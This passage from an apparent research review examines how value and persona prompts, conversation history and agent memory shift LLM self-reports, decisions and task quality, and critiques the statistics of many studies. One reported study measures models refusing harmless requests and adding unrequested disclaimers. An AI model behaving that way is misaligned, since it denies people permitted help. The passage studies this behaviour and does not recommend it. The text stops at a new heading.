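Refusal carried over most and hallucination least. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues interpret this as a "geometric trap", in which a model does not easily move from one region of its activations to another. That is a strong interpretation, because the data cover only three behaviours and the 18 points cluster by behaviour, so much of the correlation may come from refusal being high on both measures. A large angle also doesn't show that the distance keeps the model where it is.

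A more serious problem with the carry-over score is that the team placed similar questions next to each other in each conversation. Two neighbouring questions about weapons might both get refusals because both are about weapons, whatever the first reply said. When the team shuffled the questions so that the conversation had no coherent topic, carry-over largely disappeared, although the angles stayed about the same. The team concludes that an incoherent history has less influence, but carry-over would also have dropped if the similarity between neighbouring questions had produced most of it.

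Simhi and colleagues ran a better test on Llama-3.1-8B, in which they kept the question the same and varied only whether the previous reply showed the behaviour. Adding up the probabilities they report gives scores of 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, and between 1.03 and 1.20 overall. So previous behaviour does seem to have some influence of its own, but it is much smaller than the main scores suggest. (This test covered one model, and only questions that it had answered both ways.)

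### Removing the prompt or the history

None of these experiments removed a value prompt. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play characters in 40 unfinished stories. Each character had a persona card with traits, relationships and goals. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice, the researchers replaced the card with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and had the model choose again. The character's name, factual memories and history stayed in place.

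A judge model rated how forcefully the character acted on a five-label scale, from giving way to crossing a line through threats, theft or deception. It also marked which labels the persona card supported. Depending on the model, 80 to 86 percent of actions fell within the supported range with the card, and 72 to 81 percent did without it.

Removing the card therefore made surprisingly little difference, which has two possible explanations. The model may have been inclined to act that way even without the persona, which is the researchers' main interpretation. Or it may have continued the character from the history it wrote while it still had the card. The researchers acknowledge that reusing a history can hide some of the persona's effect. They also ran whole stories in which GPT-5.5 never had persona cards. In interviews, its characters matched the missing cards fairly well at first, but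 their trait scores had fallen by 13 points out of 100 by the end. So the model could infer much of a character from the story but didn't maintain it. These runs still don't show how much of the 72 to 81 percent came from continuing an earlier character, because their characters never had a card to remove.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) instead removed the earlier conversation and kept the role. It addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients, and the models produced stories in which training was a chaotic childhood or a punishment. Removing the earlier conversation changed the frequency of these themes by only 0.13 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41), so the role and the current question were apparently enough to reproduce most of the story. The experiment measured themes in the models' descriptions of themselves,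 and the confidence interval does not rule out a moderate effect of history.

For a full sequence of influence, withdrawal and new measurement, the best example comes from research on facts. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user push a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question over several turns and then withdraw it. The measure was

residual influence = P(wrong answer after withdrawal) − P(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

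With Mistral-7B on one set of questions, the average probability of the wrong answer was 0.09 in a clean conversation and 0.92 under pressure. It was still 0.75 after the user asked the model to ignore the earlier preference. Across 14 combinations of model and dataset, this kind of request restored clean behaviour in only two, and a retraction by the user also worked in only two. Deleting the conversation worked in all 14, as expected, because the model was then answering from a nearly clean context. A neutral summary worked in 11, although Ding and colleagues found that summaries did not reset the drift in a coding agent's style.

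All seven models were fairly small, and newer ones may recover better. The more important limit is that the conversations contained both the user's claims and the model's replies agreeing with them, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate their effects.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have set a value with a prompt, removed the prompt but kept the ordinary conversation that followed it, and then measured the model's values again. The closest evidence about values comes from Yehudai's team, which gave seven models a completed questionnaire, but a completed questionnaire is a much stronger cue than a few replies about an everyday topic such as groceries.

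A direct test would need four conditions, with the same user messages in each.

| Condition | Earlier replies written | Value prompt at the time of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| A | Without the value prompt | Absent |
| B | With the value prompt | Present |
| C | With the value prompt | Absent |
| D | Without the value prompt | Present |

The share of the shift that remains after removal would then be

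carry-over share = (C − A) / (B − A)

If a model's average rating for power were 2 in condition A, 5 in B and 3.5 in C, half of the shift would have carried over. Because the user's messages are identical, only the model's replies could cause the difference between A and C, which avoids the problem in Shnaidman's design. Condition D would show how well the prompt works when the earlier replies don't support it.

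As in tests of drift, the value should be one the default persona doesn't already favour. Researchers would also need to vary the conversation. Going by Paul's case, a discussion of ambition and status should preserve a power prompt's effect better than a list of recipes. Adding neutral messages after the prompt is removed would show how quickly the effect fades. Testing advice as well as questionnaire answers would show whether the value is still enacted or only represented.

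### Memory between sessions

An agent with external memory can retain information in a new conversation even after the prompt is removed. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes three places where an agent can keep information: the model's weights, the current context, and external memory. Developers can use external memory to carry a persona into a new conversation.

Agent systems differ in whether a stored persona can change. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system that keeps the persona in its own file, fixed for the agent's lifetime and separate from what the agent learns across sessions. The paper's stated reason is that mixing the two makes behaviour shift unpredictably as memory grows. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which builds digital versions of its users, stores inferred values and limits on behaviour in a record that it keeps updating with newly expressed beliefs and preferences.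 Such a record helps a persona last, but it could also make drift permanent if the software saved a value that the model had expressed only because of an earlier prompt or an unusual conversation.

Stored memories can influence a model even when they contain no instruction. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models short memories about a user's personal life, then asked them to do unrelated professional tasks with software tools. In one case, the memory was that the user skims novels, and the risk was that the model would choose a quick check over a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. They counted how many important settings were worse than those chosen by a model with no memories. Memories that suggested a trait such as impatience or thrift worsened between 38 and 83 percent of these settings, depending on the model,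 while neutral memories worsened between 5 and 12 percent.

These figures are worst cases, because the researchers had refined each scenario to produce as much change as possible. When they swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85 percent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 percent for GPT-5.4. The memories also described the user, not the assistant, so the experiment did not test a value prompt stored in memory.

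A prompted value could outlast its prompt through memory software. Dabas and colleagues found that this software often stores a preference as a general rule, without its personal context. If a budget assistant prompted to value security recommends safe investments and the user accepts, the software might save the note "prefers low-risk options". In the next session, the model would treat this as a fact about the user, even if the value prompt had been deleted.

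## Does the model act on the values it was given?

Prompts change what a model does much less predictably than what it says about itself. The prompts that shift behaviour a great deal usually name or clearly imply an action that the task allows. Most of the evidence concerns personality traits and personas, though one large study tested agents that were given rankings of values in their prompts.

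Questionnaires are weak evidence of transfer, since a model can often score well by matching an item's wording to its prompt. To act on an instruction to value security when advising a user about a bonus, a model has to recognise that security is relevant, work out which advice serves it, and give security more weight than it otherwise would. The model could fail at any of these steps and still get a perfect questionnaire score.

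### The Personality Illusion

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 models trained to follow instructions, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Prompts gave the models either an agreeable or a self-regulated persona. Each persona came in three styles of prompt, with three sets of adjectives per style. A typical prompt for the agreeable persona read "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The self-regulated character was "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented".

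The models filled in two personality questionnaires, then did a task. For the agreeable persona, the task measured sycophancy by how often the model switched its answer to a moral dilemma. The model first answered yes or no, then saw the same dilemma with a message from a user who thought the opposite answer was more ethical. Agreeable people tend to go along with others, so the persona should have increased switching.

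For the self-regulated persona, the researchers adapted the Columbia Card Task, a standard test of risk-taking. The model is given the number of winning and losing cards among 32 face-down cards. Winning cards add points, while a losing card subtracts points and ends the game. The model's answer is the number of cards it would turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk. People with good self-regulation usually take fewer risks.

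| Persona | Measure | Coefficient across the three prompt styles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The paper's main example contrasts a coefficient of 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness with one of 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67). These numbers are easy to misread, because they don't measure how far the persona moved each score. They come from logistic regressions that work backwards, from the score to the prompt:

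log odds that the model had the persona = a + β × score in standard deviations

An agreeableness score one standard deviation higher (β = 3.95) multiplies the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by e^3.95, or about 52. The same increase in the sycophancy score (β = 0.03) multiplies them by only 1.03. So someone could usually tell from the questionnaires alone which models had the persona, but would be practically guessing from the sycophancy scores alone.

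At least one prompt style gave a highly significant result for sycophancy, so the researchers' description, "little or inconsistent effect", is more accurate than saying the persona had no effect. None of the three results for risk-taking was significant.

### Were these fair tests?

One objection is that a trait might not produce the same behaviour in a model as in a person, or even the behaviour the researchers expected. In the second dilemma prompt, the researchers ask what the model thinks is more ethical. A compassionate character could have a compassionate reason for its first answer, and would then have no obvious reason to change that answer because a user disagreed.

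The card task has a more serious problem. Its prompt tells the model to maximise its total points, so there is a best answer that doesn't depend on personality. Suppose 29 cards win 10 points each and 3 cards lose 50. After k winning cards, the average gain from turning one more is

[10 × (29 − k) − 50 × 3] / (32 − k)

The expected gain from turning another card is positive until 14 cards have been turned, when it falls to zero. A disciplined player who wants the most points should turn 14 cards, and so should an impulsive player who follows the instructions. If the model without a persona turned only eight, becoming more disciplined would mean turning more cards and so taking more risk. The null result for risk-taking is therefore poor evidence that the persona failed to transfer.

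Larger models also did somewhat better in another part of the study, which used no trait personas. Han and colleagues measured how often the models' self-reported traits were related to behaviour in the same direction as in people. Chance would give 50 percent. The smaller LLaMA and Qwen models scored between 43 and 50 percent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64, GPT-4o 68 and Qwen3-235B 82, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. The persona experiment pooled all 12 models, so it could have missed a real effect in the largest ones. All 12 are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

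In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) addressed the worry about human traits by writing a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models, some much newer, answered each of 300 items 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of those replies.

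The models' descriptions of themselves were consistent but barely related to how people rated their replies. The average correlation was 0.09, although the human ratings agreed reasonably well with those of three judge models (0.51). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. The highest correlation was for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

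So the gap between self-report and behaviour isn't just a result of borrowing traits from human psychology. But Contreras used no personas and compared models with one another, and a model could misjudge how cautious it is relative to other models and still become more cautious when a prompt tells it to.

### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) studied the same gap for values, again without value prompts. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics and tested 56 of Schwartz's more specific values in each combination, such as health in Nigeria. The models rated their agreement with each value and, separately, chose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. For health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power but chose the action that expressed it.

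By a simple count, the seven models contradicted themselves in only 14 to 19 percent of cases. A model that endorsed values at random 75 percent of the time in both tasks would contradict itself in 37.5 percent. The reported alignment rates look much worse, at 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo, because they are F1 scores. Given how the researchers coded the answers, these scores exclude every case in which a model endorsed a value and then acted on it, which were most of the cases.

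Stated values therefore predicted choices to some extent. However, the model was choosing between written descriptions of actions, such as "I make decisions for my team", that were meant to show whether a person holds the value. Picking one is more like answering another questionnaire than making decisions for a team.

### Agents that can change something

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring action. Its 394 small software environments let an agent use tools to look up and change records, so the agent's choices had consequences inside the test. Each of the 4,335 tasks set two values against each other without naming either. A judge model scored what the agent did, and was told to give more weight to tool calls and their results than to the agent's stated reasoning.

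The same model could rank values quite differently when it acted than when it answered multiple-choice questions. Among five moral concerns, GPT-5.4 put loyalty first and fairness fourth on multiple-choice versions of the tasks, but put fairness first and care last as an agent.

The researchers then tried to change these rankings. This is the most direct test of whether agents act on prompted values. They gave each of three agents a target order as different as possible from its usual one. GPT-5.4's target order was care, authority, purity, loyalty, fairness. With a prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values reached exactly the target rank.

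That is barely an improvement, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had one value at its target rank before anyone prompted them. But the prompt did transfer in part. It moved care from fifth to second in GPT-5.4, close to its target of first, and counting only exact ranks is a crude measure that misses this change.

The same instructions worked much better as a "skill", a package of instructions that agent programs such as Codex or Claude Code make available to the model while it works. Skills put an average of 3.7 values at the target rank, and GPT-5.4 in Codex reproduced the whole target order. The comparison favors skills, because Dong and colleagues took each agent's best result from several programs, while the 1.3 came from a single basic setup. Changing the program alone also shifted the agents' values. Still, a value prompt that fails in one setup may work in another with the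 same wording.

A prompted value can also influence behavior too strongly. In a small demonstration, *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) had GPT-4o play an IT professional deciding how to spend the evening after work. With self-direction fixed at 0.9 out of 1, the character almost always went to the gym when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and still went 93 percent of the time at 0.6. The researchers argue that many real people who value self-direction would be too tired to go. One invented scenario can't establish how common this is, but it illustrates how a model could treat a prompted value as a rule and give little weight to circumstances.

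### Which parts of a persona reach a decision?

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) found much larger effects on decisions than Han's team did. They simulated a hospital department of seven agents discussing 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. One agent, the chair, made the final decision. They changed only the prompts for the chair and its deputy, and kept the reports on each patient the same.

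The chair had an autocratic, avoidant or consultative persona, or none. The researchers wrote two versions of each persona. One gave rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly and rejecting objections. The other described only traits and motives, such as self-esteem that depends on being right, and avoided mentioning surgery, tests or the patient's family.

With rules, the autocratic chair decided to operate immediately in 93 percent of runs and the avoidant chair in 2 percent, compared with 57 percent for a chair without a persona. The consultative chair, at 52 percent, did not differ detectably from the chair without a persona. The personas mainly changed the timing of surgery. The avoidant chair still planned surgery in 88 percent of runs, but usually ordered more tests first.

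Prompts that described only traits kept 57 percent of the autocratic persona's effect on immediate surgery and 76 percent of the avoidant persona's. This is good evidence that a persona can influence decisions without telling the model what to do, but the model's decisions reflected only some parts of each persona.

| Chair | Behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | Operates immediately | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
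| Autocratic | Tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autocratic | Warning signs left unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic | Plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant | Orders more tests before deciding | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Avoidant | Tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Avoidant | Involves the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

The trait descriptions affected how soon the chair committed itself and, especially for the avoidant chair, how much it checked. They did not make it ignore warning signs, drop its fallback plan or pass the decision to the family. Bai and colleagues point out that such behaviours would break norms of clinical practice, and suggest that training may have suppressed them.

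It's also possible that the model didn't connect the traits with those actions. Involving the family is only one of many ways to share responsibility. That explanation works less well for the autocratic chair, which was explicitly described as tending to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view, yet overlooked no more warning signs than the neutral chair did. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers propose repeating it with models that have had less safety training.

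One case suggests how the rules could affect the chair's decisions. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans showed both a compressed spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain. The neutral chair reached a different conclusion in each of three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking got worse and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

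The main effects were similar when the researchers reworded the rules and when they switched the chair and deputy to GPT-5.6 Terra. Those checks covered only ten cases, with one run of each. Because the deputy's prompt always changed with the chair's, some of the effect may come from the deputy. The study tested leadership styles, so a prompt that named only a value might do less.

The results probably differ from Han's in large part because the tasks differ. Whether to operate now or wait is a judgement call on which doctors disagree, and a chair's anxiety can easily affect it. In a card game with a stated goal, a disciplined character has much less to decide.

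### The story around the task

A persona that works in one task may not work in another. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same stages, turn limits and types of action but different stories, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. At each turn, the model could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move. Three models played a total of 1,890 sessions with ten personas, such as a methodical learner or a confident one.

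The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the theft game. But in the disease game, two of the three models were less likely to succeed when they talked more.

The ratio depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. Three stories that were more alike would have explained less, and ten personas that were more extreme would have explained more. Personas also mattered a good deal within a single game. The ratio is less informative than the result from a classifier trained to recognise personas from behaviour in one game, which identified them correctly only 10.4 percent of the time in another, where guessing would give 10 percent.

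Some personas did carry over, which Wang and colleagues attribute to "behavioral anchors", persona traits that correspond to an available action. Their statistical support for this is partly circular. They define an anchor as a behaviour that differs from the average in the same direction in every game, then show that personas with more anchors behave more consistently across games, which the definition already makes likely.

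A rewriting experiment with GPT-4o is better evidence. One persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", which corresponds directly to talking. The researchers replaced this with "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making" and rewrote the rest of the description in the same style. The correlation measuring consistency across games fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

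The paper reports this as a 95 percent drop, but the starting figure of 0.22 was already below 0.33, the upper limit of what chance would usually produce according to the researchers' own test. The new wording is obscure as well as abstract, and plain abstract language might have done better. The figure for a second persona, which was told to examine every available source once, fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite. Together the two results make a reasonable case that naming actions helps, though they cover only two personas on one model.

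How well a persona carries over into the model's actions seems to depend more on whether its description implies a recognisable way of doing the task than on how many action words it contains. In the main experiment, the persona that skims and moves on was among the most consistent, though its description contains no action words, while the persona for covering every source has four and was among the least consistent. Those four words apply to all types of action.

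Even direct orders didn't cancel the effect of the story. When told to spend at least 60 percent of its actions on one type, GPT-4o used that type more in eight of nine combinations of order and game, but the size of the increase depended on the game. The order to run tests failed in the theft game, where the model already ran many of them.

### Turning a value into an action

These results suggest that a value prompt is most likely to affect behaviour when the model can identify which action serves the value, when the task allows that action, and when the model would not have taken it without the prompt. A developer has little control over the last two conditions, but can rewrite the prompt to make it clearer which actions serve the value.

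Take the household-budget assistant again. Its original prompt says only that it greatly values security. A user with $2,000 in savings and monthly expenses of $1,500 asks what to do with a $3,000 bonus. The assistant might praise the peace of mind that savings bring and then recommend the same split between saving and spending as it would have without the prompt. A rewritten prompt could say:

*Before suggesting a use for spare money, find out how many months of expenses the user has saved. If it is less than three, recommend making up the difference first.*

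Three months of expenses come to $4,500, so the user is $2,500 short. The assistant should recommend saving $2,500 of the bonus and can discuss the other $500 freely. The new prompt specifies when security matters, what to do about it and how much priority to give it, all of which the original left to the model.

The developer could compare the two prompts by asking about many such bonuses and measuring how much more the assistant recommends saving with each prompt than with none. The test should include users whom the unprompted assistant would advise to save less than the rule requires, because otherwise the assistant could follow the rule without changing its advice.

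The rewritten prompt is also narrower. It doesn't cover whether to choose a fixed-rate or a variable-rate mortgage, while "you greatly value security" at least suggests the fixed rate. A developer could keep the general sentence and add the rule as an example. Questions about mortgages would then be a useful test, because no rule covers them. If the assistant favoured fixed rates more than it did without the prompt, the value would have influenced its advice beyond the savings rule, which would not be the case if only its advice about bonuses changed.

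## Does changing one value change unrelated choices?

A sentence such as "you greatly value security" in a prompt can influence choices that have nothing to do with security. This spillover is common, and telling the model to be neutral about the unrelated choice often fails to prevent it. Ren and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. Their main experiments test whether a prompt can achieve selective control, which means changing only the intended choices. The prompts described a user's attitude to risk or to waiting for rewards, which resembles a value, but none named a Schwartz value. In a ten-turn check, a taste for risk also changed a model's choice of wallpapers and ringtones.

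### Phone cases and sales regions

In one example, the prompt describes a user who prefers either variable or stable outcomes when the expected value is the same. The model then makes two choices for this user. The risk preference should affect the choice between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales, but not the choice between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one with the same price, fit and grip.

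Ren and colleagues varied what the prompt said about colour.

| Colour preference | Sentence added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Unstated | None |
| Stated | "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes." |
| Declared absent | "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation." |

When the prompt states a preference, a model can pass the test by always picking the muted case. Stating that there is no preference removes this shortcut. The model then has to choose tangerine as often for the risk-seeking user as for the cautious one, but it doesn't have to split its choices evenly between the cases and could always choose pewter.

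The measure of failure is the total variation distance between the two sets of choices:

sensitivity = ½ × sum over options of |P(option, risk-seeking user) − P(option, cautious user)|

Suppose the model picks tangerine 80 percent of the time for the risk-seeking user and 40 percent for the cautious one. It picks pewter the other 20 and 60 percent of the time, so the sensitivity is ½ × (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40. Ren's team counted anything above 0.15 as a shift. Because a model that ignored the persona would get 0, the best possible score, they also checked that the persona affected the choice of sales region.

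### The neutrality gap

Ren and colleagues ran 477 test cases on each of five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). When the prompt stated a preference on the unrelated matter, 0 to 3.6 percent of cases shifted, depending on the model, compared with 37.7 to 76.3 percent when the prompt said the user had no preference. They call this difference the neutrality gap.

Those cases reused only 40 question texts, so the team also tried 160 new questions, with one of the five models replaced. The table shows the share of questions where the choice shifted.

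| Model | Preference unstated | Preference stated | Preference declared absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 0% | 51% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 76% | 0.3% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 79% | 0% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 93% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 0% | 67% |

For Gemma-2 and Qwen3.5-9B, declaring no preference was no better than leaving colour out of the prompt, at least by this count. When a choice shifted under both prompts, it nearly always shifted in the same direction, so the declaration seems to leave the original association in place.

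The models may shift because they match options by intensity, pairing bold gambles with bold colours. All five models shifted on all 40 questions about vivid and muted colours. When the choice was between red and blue of equal saturation, OLMo-2 shifted on none of 40 questions and Qwen3 on three, but Gemma-2 still shifted on 39. Intensity therefore explains much of the effect in OLMo-2 and Qwen3 but little of it in Gemma-2.

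When the researchers asked what the prompt said about the user's preference, the models usually answered correctly, so they had not overlooked the declaration. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and new question, the model reported the preference correctly at least 90 percent of the time and still shifted its choice. As with value questionnaires, a model's accurate statement about a preference was poor evidence of how it would choose.

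Stating a colour preference can change a model's choices about risk. On the new questions that paired risk with vivid or muted colours, telling the model that the user liked muted colours left only 12 percent of the risk persona's intended effect in OLMo-2 and 31 percent in Qwen3, but 93 percent in Mistral. A developer who states a colour preference to keep colour from affecting an experiment on risk could therefore ruin the experiment.

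The neutrality tests required exact probabilities, so Ren's team could run them only on open-weight models, none of which are among the strongest available. The team also tested eight models through commercial services, leaving the unrelated preference unstated. On average, these models chose flashier options 43 percentage points more often with the risk-seeking persona than with a profile of a cautious user. The increase was 10 points for Kimi K2.6, 38 for GPT-5.5 and 80 for Gemini 3 Flash. Not every persona has this effect. In a separate test on similar questions, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 gave ratings near the ends of the scale 99 percent of the time with the risk-seeking persona, but only 12 percent of the time with punctual and detail-oriented personas.

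Spillover also extends well beyond risk and colour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised each of 24 traits separately, including cooperation, narcissism and sycophancy, using system prompts, worked examples or two kinds of training. The other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much as the intended one. That figure averages the size of changes regardless of direction, so it includes some random noise, and some of the traits are naturally related. But system prompts caused a very similar pattern of changes in the two models that received them (rank correlation 0.83), which noise would not produce.

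### Brochure colours and investments

Spillover onto phone cases sounds harmless, but it can distort a result that a researcher cares about. Ren's team gave models 60 choices between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt said that the user had no colour preference and that the funds' brochure colours had been assigned at random. The effect of the risk persona was

effect = P(volatile fund, risk-seeking user) − P(volatile fund, cautious user)

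The average effect was 0.950 when the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund had a muted one. Swapping the irrelevant brochure colours lowered the estimate by 25.5 percentage points, to 0.695.

The average combines models with large gaps and models with almost none. The gap was 53.6 points for OLMo-2, 49.9 for Qwen3 and 25.6 for Gemma-2, but 1.6 for Qwen2.5 and −3.2 for Mistral. Confusion about the funds doesn't explain the gaps, because the models identified the more volatile fund 99 percent of the time. A model's ability to repeat the colour instruction also didn't predict whether it would follow it. Qwen3 correctly reported in 97.5 percent of checks that the user had no colour preference, yet it had one of the largest gaps, while Mistral was correct in only 64.6 percent and had almost no gap.

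A researcher could cancel the difference between the colourings by using each equally often and averaging the results. But on four of the five models, the averaged effect was still less than 90 percent of the effect without colours.

### How the persona reaches the choice

Ren's team used the models' attention to find where the unwanted influence enters. The risk sentence could affect how the model reads the colour sentence that follows it, or the model could look back at the risk sentence later, while comparing the phone cases. The team blocked each route separately.

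Stopping the colour sentence from drawing on the risk sentence didn't reliably reduce unwanted shifts. They fell by 72 to 88 percent when the model was prevented from attending to the risk sentence while it compared the options, but the model uses the same route to apply the risk preference to decisions about risk. The table shows the results as the team blocked this route in more and more attention heads, starting with those that contributed most to the shifts.

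| Share of heads blocked | Average sensitivity of unrelated choices | Intended effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.23 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.16 | 71% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 52% |
| All | 0.07 | 3% |

No setting gave low spillover and a strong intended effect on all five models.

A stated colour preference works in another way. The model still looks back at the risk sentence, but the colour sentence pushes the choice so hard that the risk preference can barely affect it. A simple model of a two-way choice shows why:

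P(tangerine) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + r))

Here r is the push from the risk persona and b is the push from everything else. Suppose r is +1.5 for the risk-seeking user and −1.5 for the cautious one. If nothing else favours either case, b is 0, and the model picks tangerine 82 percent of the time for the risk-seeking user and 18 percent for the cautious one. If the prompt also says that the user loves vivid colours and b rises to 6, the model picks tangerine 99.9 and 98.9 percent of the time, respectively. The sensitivity falls from 0.64 to 0.01, although r is unchanged for both users.

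In the real models, the risk persona's influence also weakened when the prompt stated a colour preference. But the example shows that a low sensitivity score doesn't prove a persona has stopped influencing a choice, because another consideration may be outweighing it.

### Which instructions limit spillover?

Telling a model what to prefer in unrelated matters stops a persona from changing those choices better than telling it what to ignore. Ren's team compared six instructions on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 with risk-seeking, flamboyant and frugal personas, using 31 combinations of model, persona and task in which the persona clearly affected the choice. An instruction succeeded if it removed most of that effect (roughly 70 percent) and kept at least 60 percent of the persona's effect on attitudes to risk.

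| Instruction | Successes out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Apply the persona only to risk or money, and use ordinary preferences elsewhere | 23 |
| Use mainstream preferences for listed kinds of task, such as wording and style | 15 |
| Use ordinary preferences for unrelated choices | 14 |
| Apply the persona only to risk or money | 13 |
| Do not let the persona affect unrelated choices | 5 |
| Label each question as not being a risk decision | 4 |

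These counts are rough because the team settled on the rule for success after two earlier versions of the analysis. The flamboyant persona is also a poor test, since a liking for showy things should affect choices of style. Excluding that persona, the combined instruction succeeded in 14 of 18 cases, asking for ordinary preferences alone also succeeded in 14, and the prohibition succeeded in five.

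A model that falls back on its ordinary preferences still has preferences, so this solution doesn't make it neutral, but it may be good enough for a developer. The maker of the household-budget assistant could write that security matters for advice about saving, borrowing and insurance, and that the assistant should otherwise answer as it normally would. Nobody has tested that wording on a value prompt.

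### Does a persona change the quality of the work?

A persona can also affect how well a model does a task, even when the persona is irrelevant to it. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta et al., 2024) found that an assigned persona could change how well a model reasoned about mathematics and logic. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) tested agents in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*. They told three models that they were, for example, Asian, Christian or a farmer, then gave them five kinds of task. These personas were demographic and stated no values.

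| Task | Effect of irrelevant personas |
|---|---|
| Operating-system commands | Fairly stable, usually within 2 to 5 points |
| Database queries | Fairly stable, usually within 2 to 5 points |
| Online shopping | Small changes, up to 3 points for race and origin personas |
| Household planning | Gains and losses, up to 14 points |
| Card game | Mostly losses, up to 26.2 points |

The largest loss was in DeepSeek-V3's card-game score, which fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the prompt said it was from Africa. Cao and colleagues see evidence of social stereotypes in such changes, but their results for race and origin suggest a simpler explanation, that any extra exchange might have disturbed the game. Card-game scores fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and persona, and Qwen3's biggest loss came with the White persona. Every persona came with a user message and a ready-made reply, while the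 baseline had no introductory exchange. A placebo introduction with the same format but no identity would have separated the two explanations.

The household results are also less certain than they look. Every score for race and origin is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests that each run had about 50 tasks. If so, a 4-point change is a difference of two tasks.

Even more trivial details can affect a model's performance on unrelated tasks. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight models a name or a favourite colour before 27 sets of questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Some scores dropped by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers compared the baseline with the worst-scoring persona in a group. The worst of several scores will often fall below a baseline by chance, so small drops are weak evidence of an effect, but chance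 can't plausibly explain a drop of almost 30 points. Their instructions for preventing such losses worked only for the largest models.

Relevant personas have more mixed effects. In the same study, telling a model that it was an expert in the subject usually helped or made no significant difference. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on requests adapted from real conversations. One request was to write a clinical guideline, with or without the role of cardiologist. Both versions included the same precise constraints, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences.

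| Model | Expert depth | Completeness of procedure | Obeying the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (four sizes) | +18 to +20 | +13 to +16 | −25 to −29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11 | +4 | −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | +10 | −20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1 | +4 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | −5 | −17 |

*Changes in percentage points when the prompt assigned a role.*

The loss in the last column is the best-supported result, because a program checked the constraints and the loss remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length. The gains in depth were scored by a judge model from the Qwen family, and the Qwen models gained most. Judge models from three other companies also found gains on a sample of 200 pairs, so bias towards Qwen models can't explain all of the gains. Personas also led models to add more unsupported statistics and names, but mainly because the answers were longer.

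A role such as cardiologist gives a model much more to act on than a named value does, so a value prompt may have smaller effects. Even so, a developer who adds a value prompt should check that the model still follows its other instructions.

### Is some spillover just good inference?

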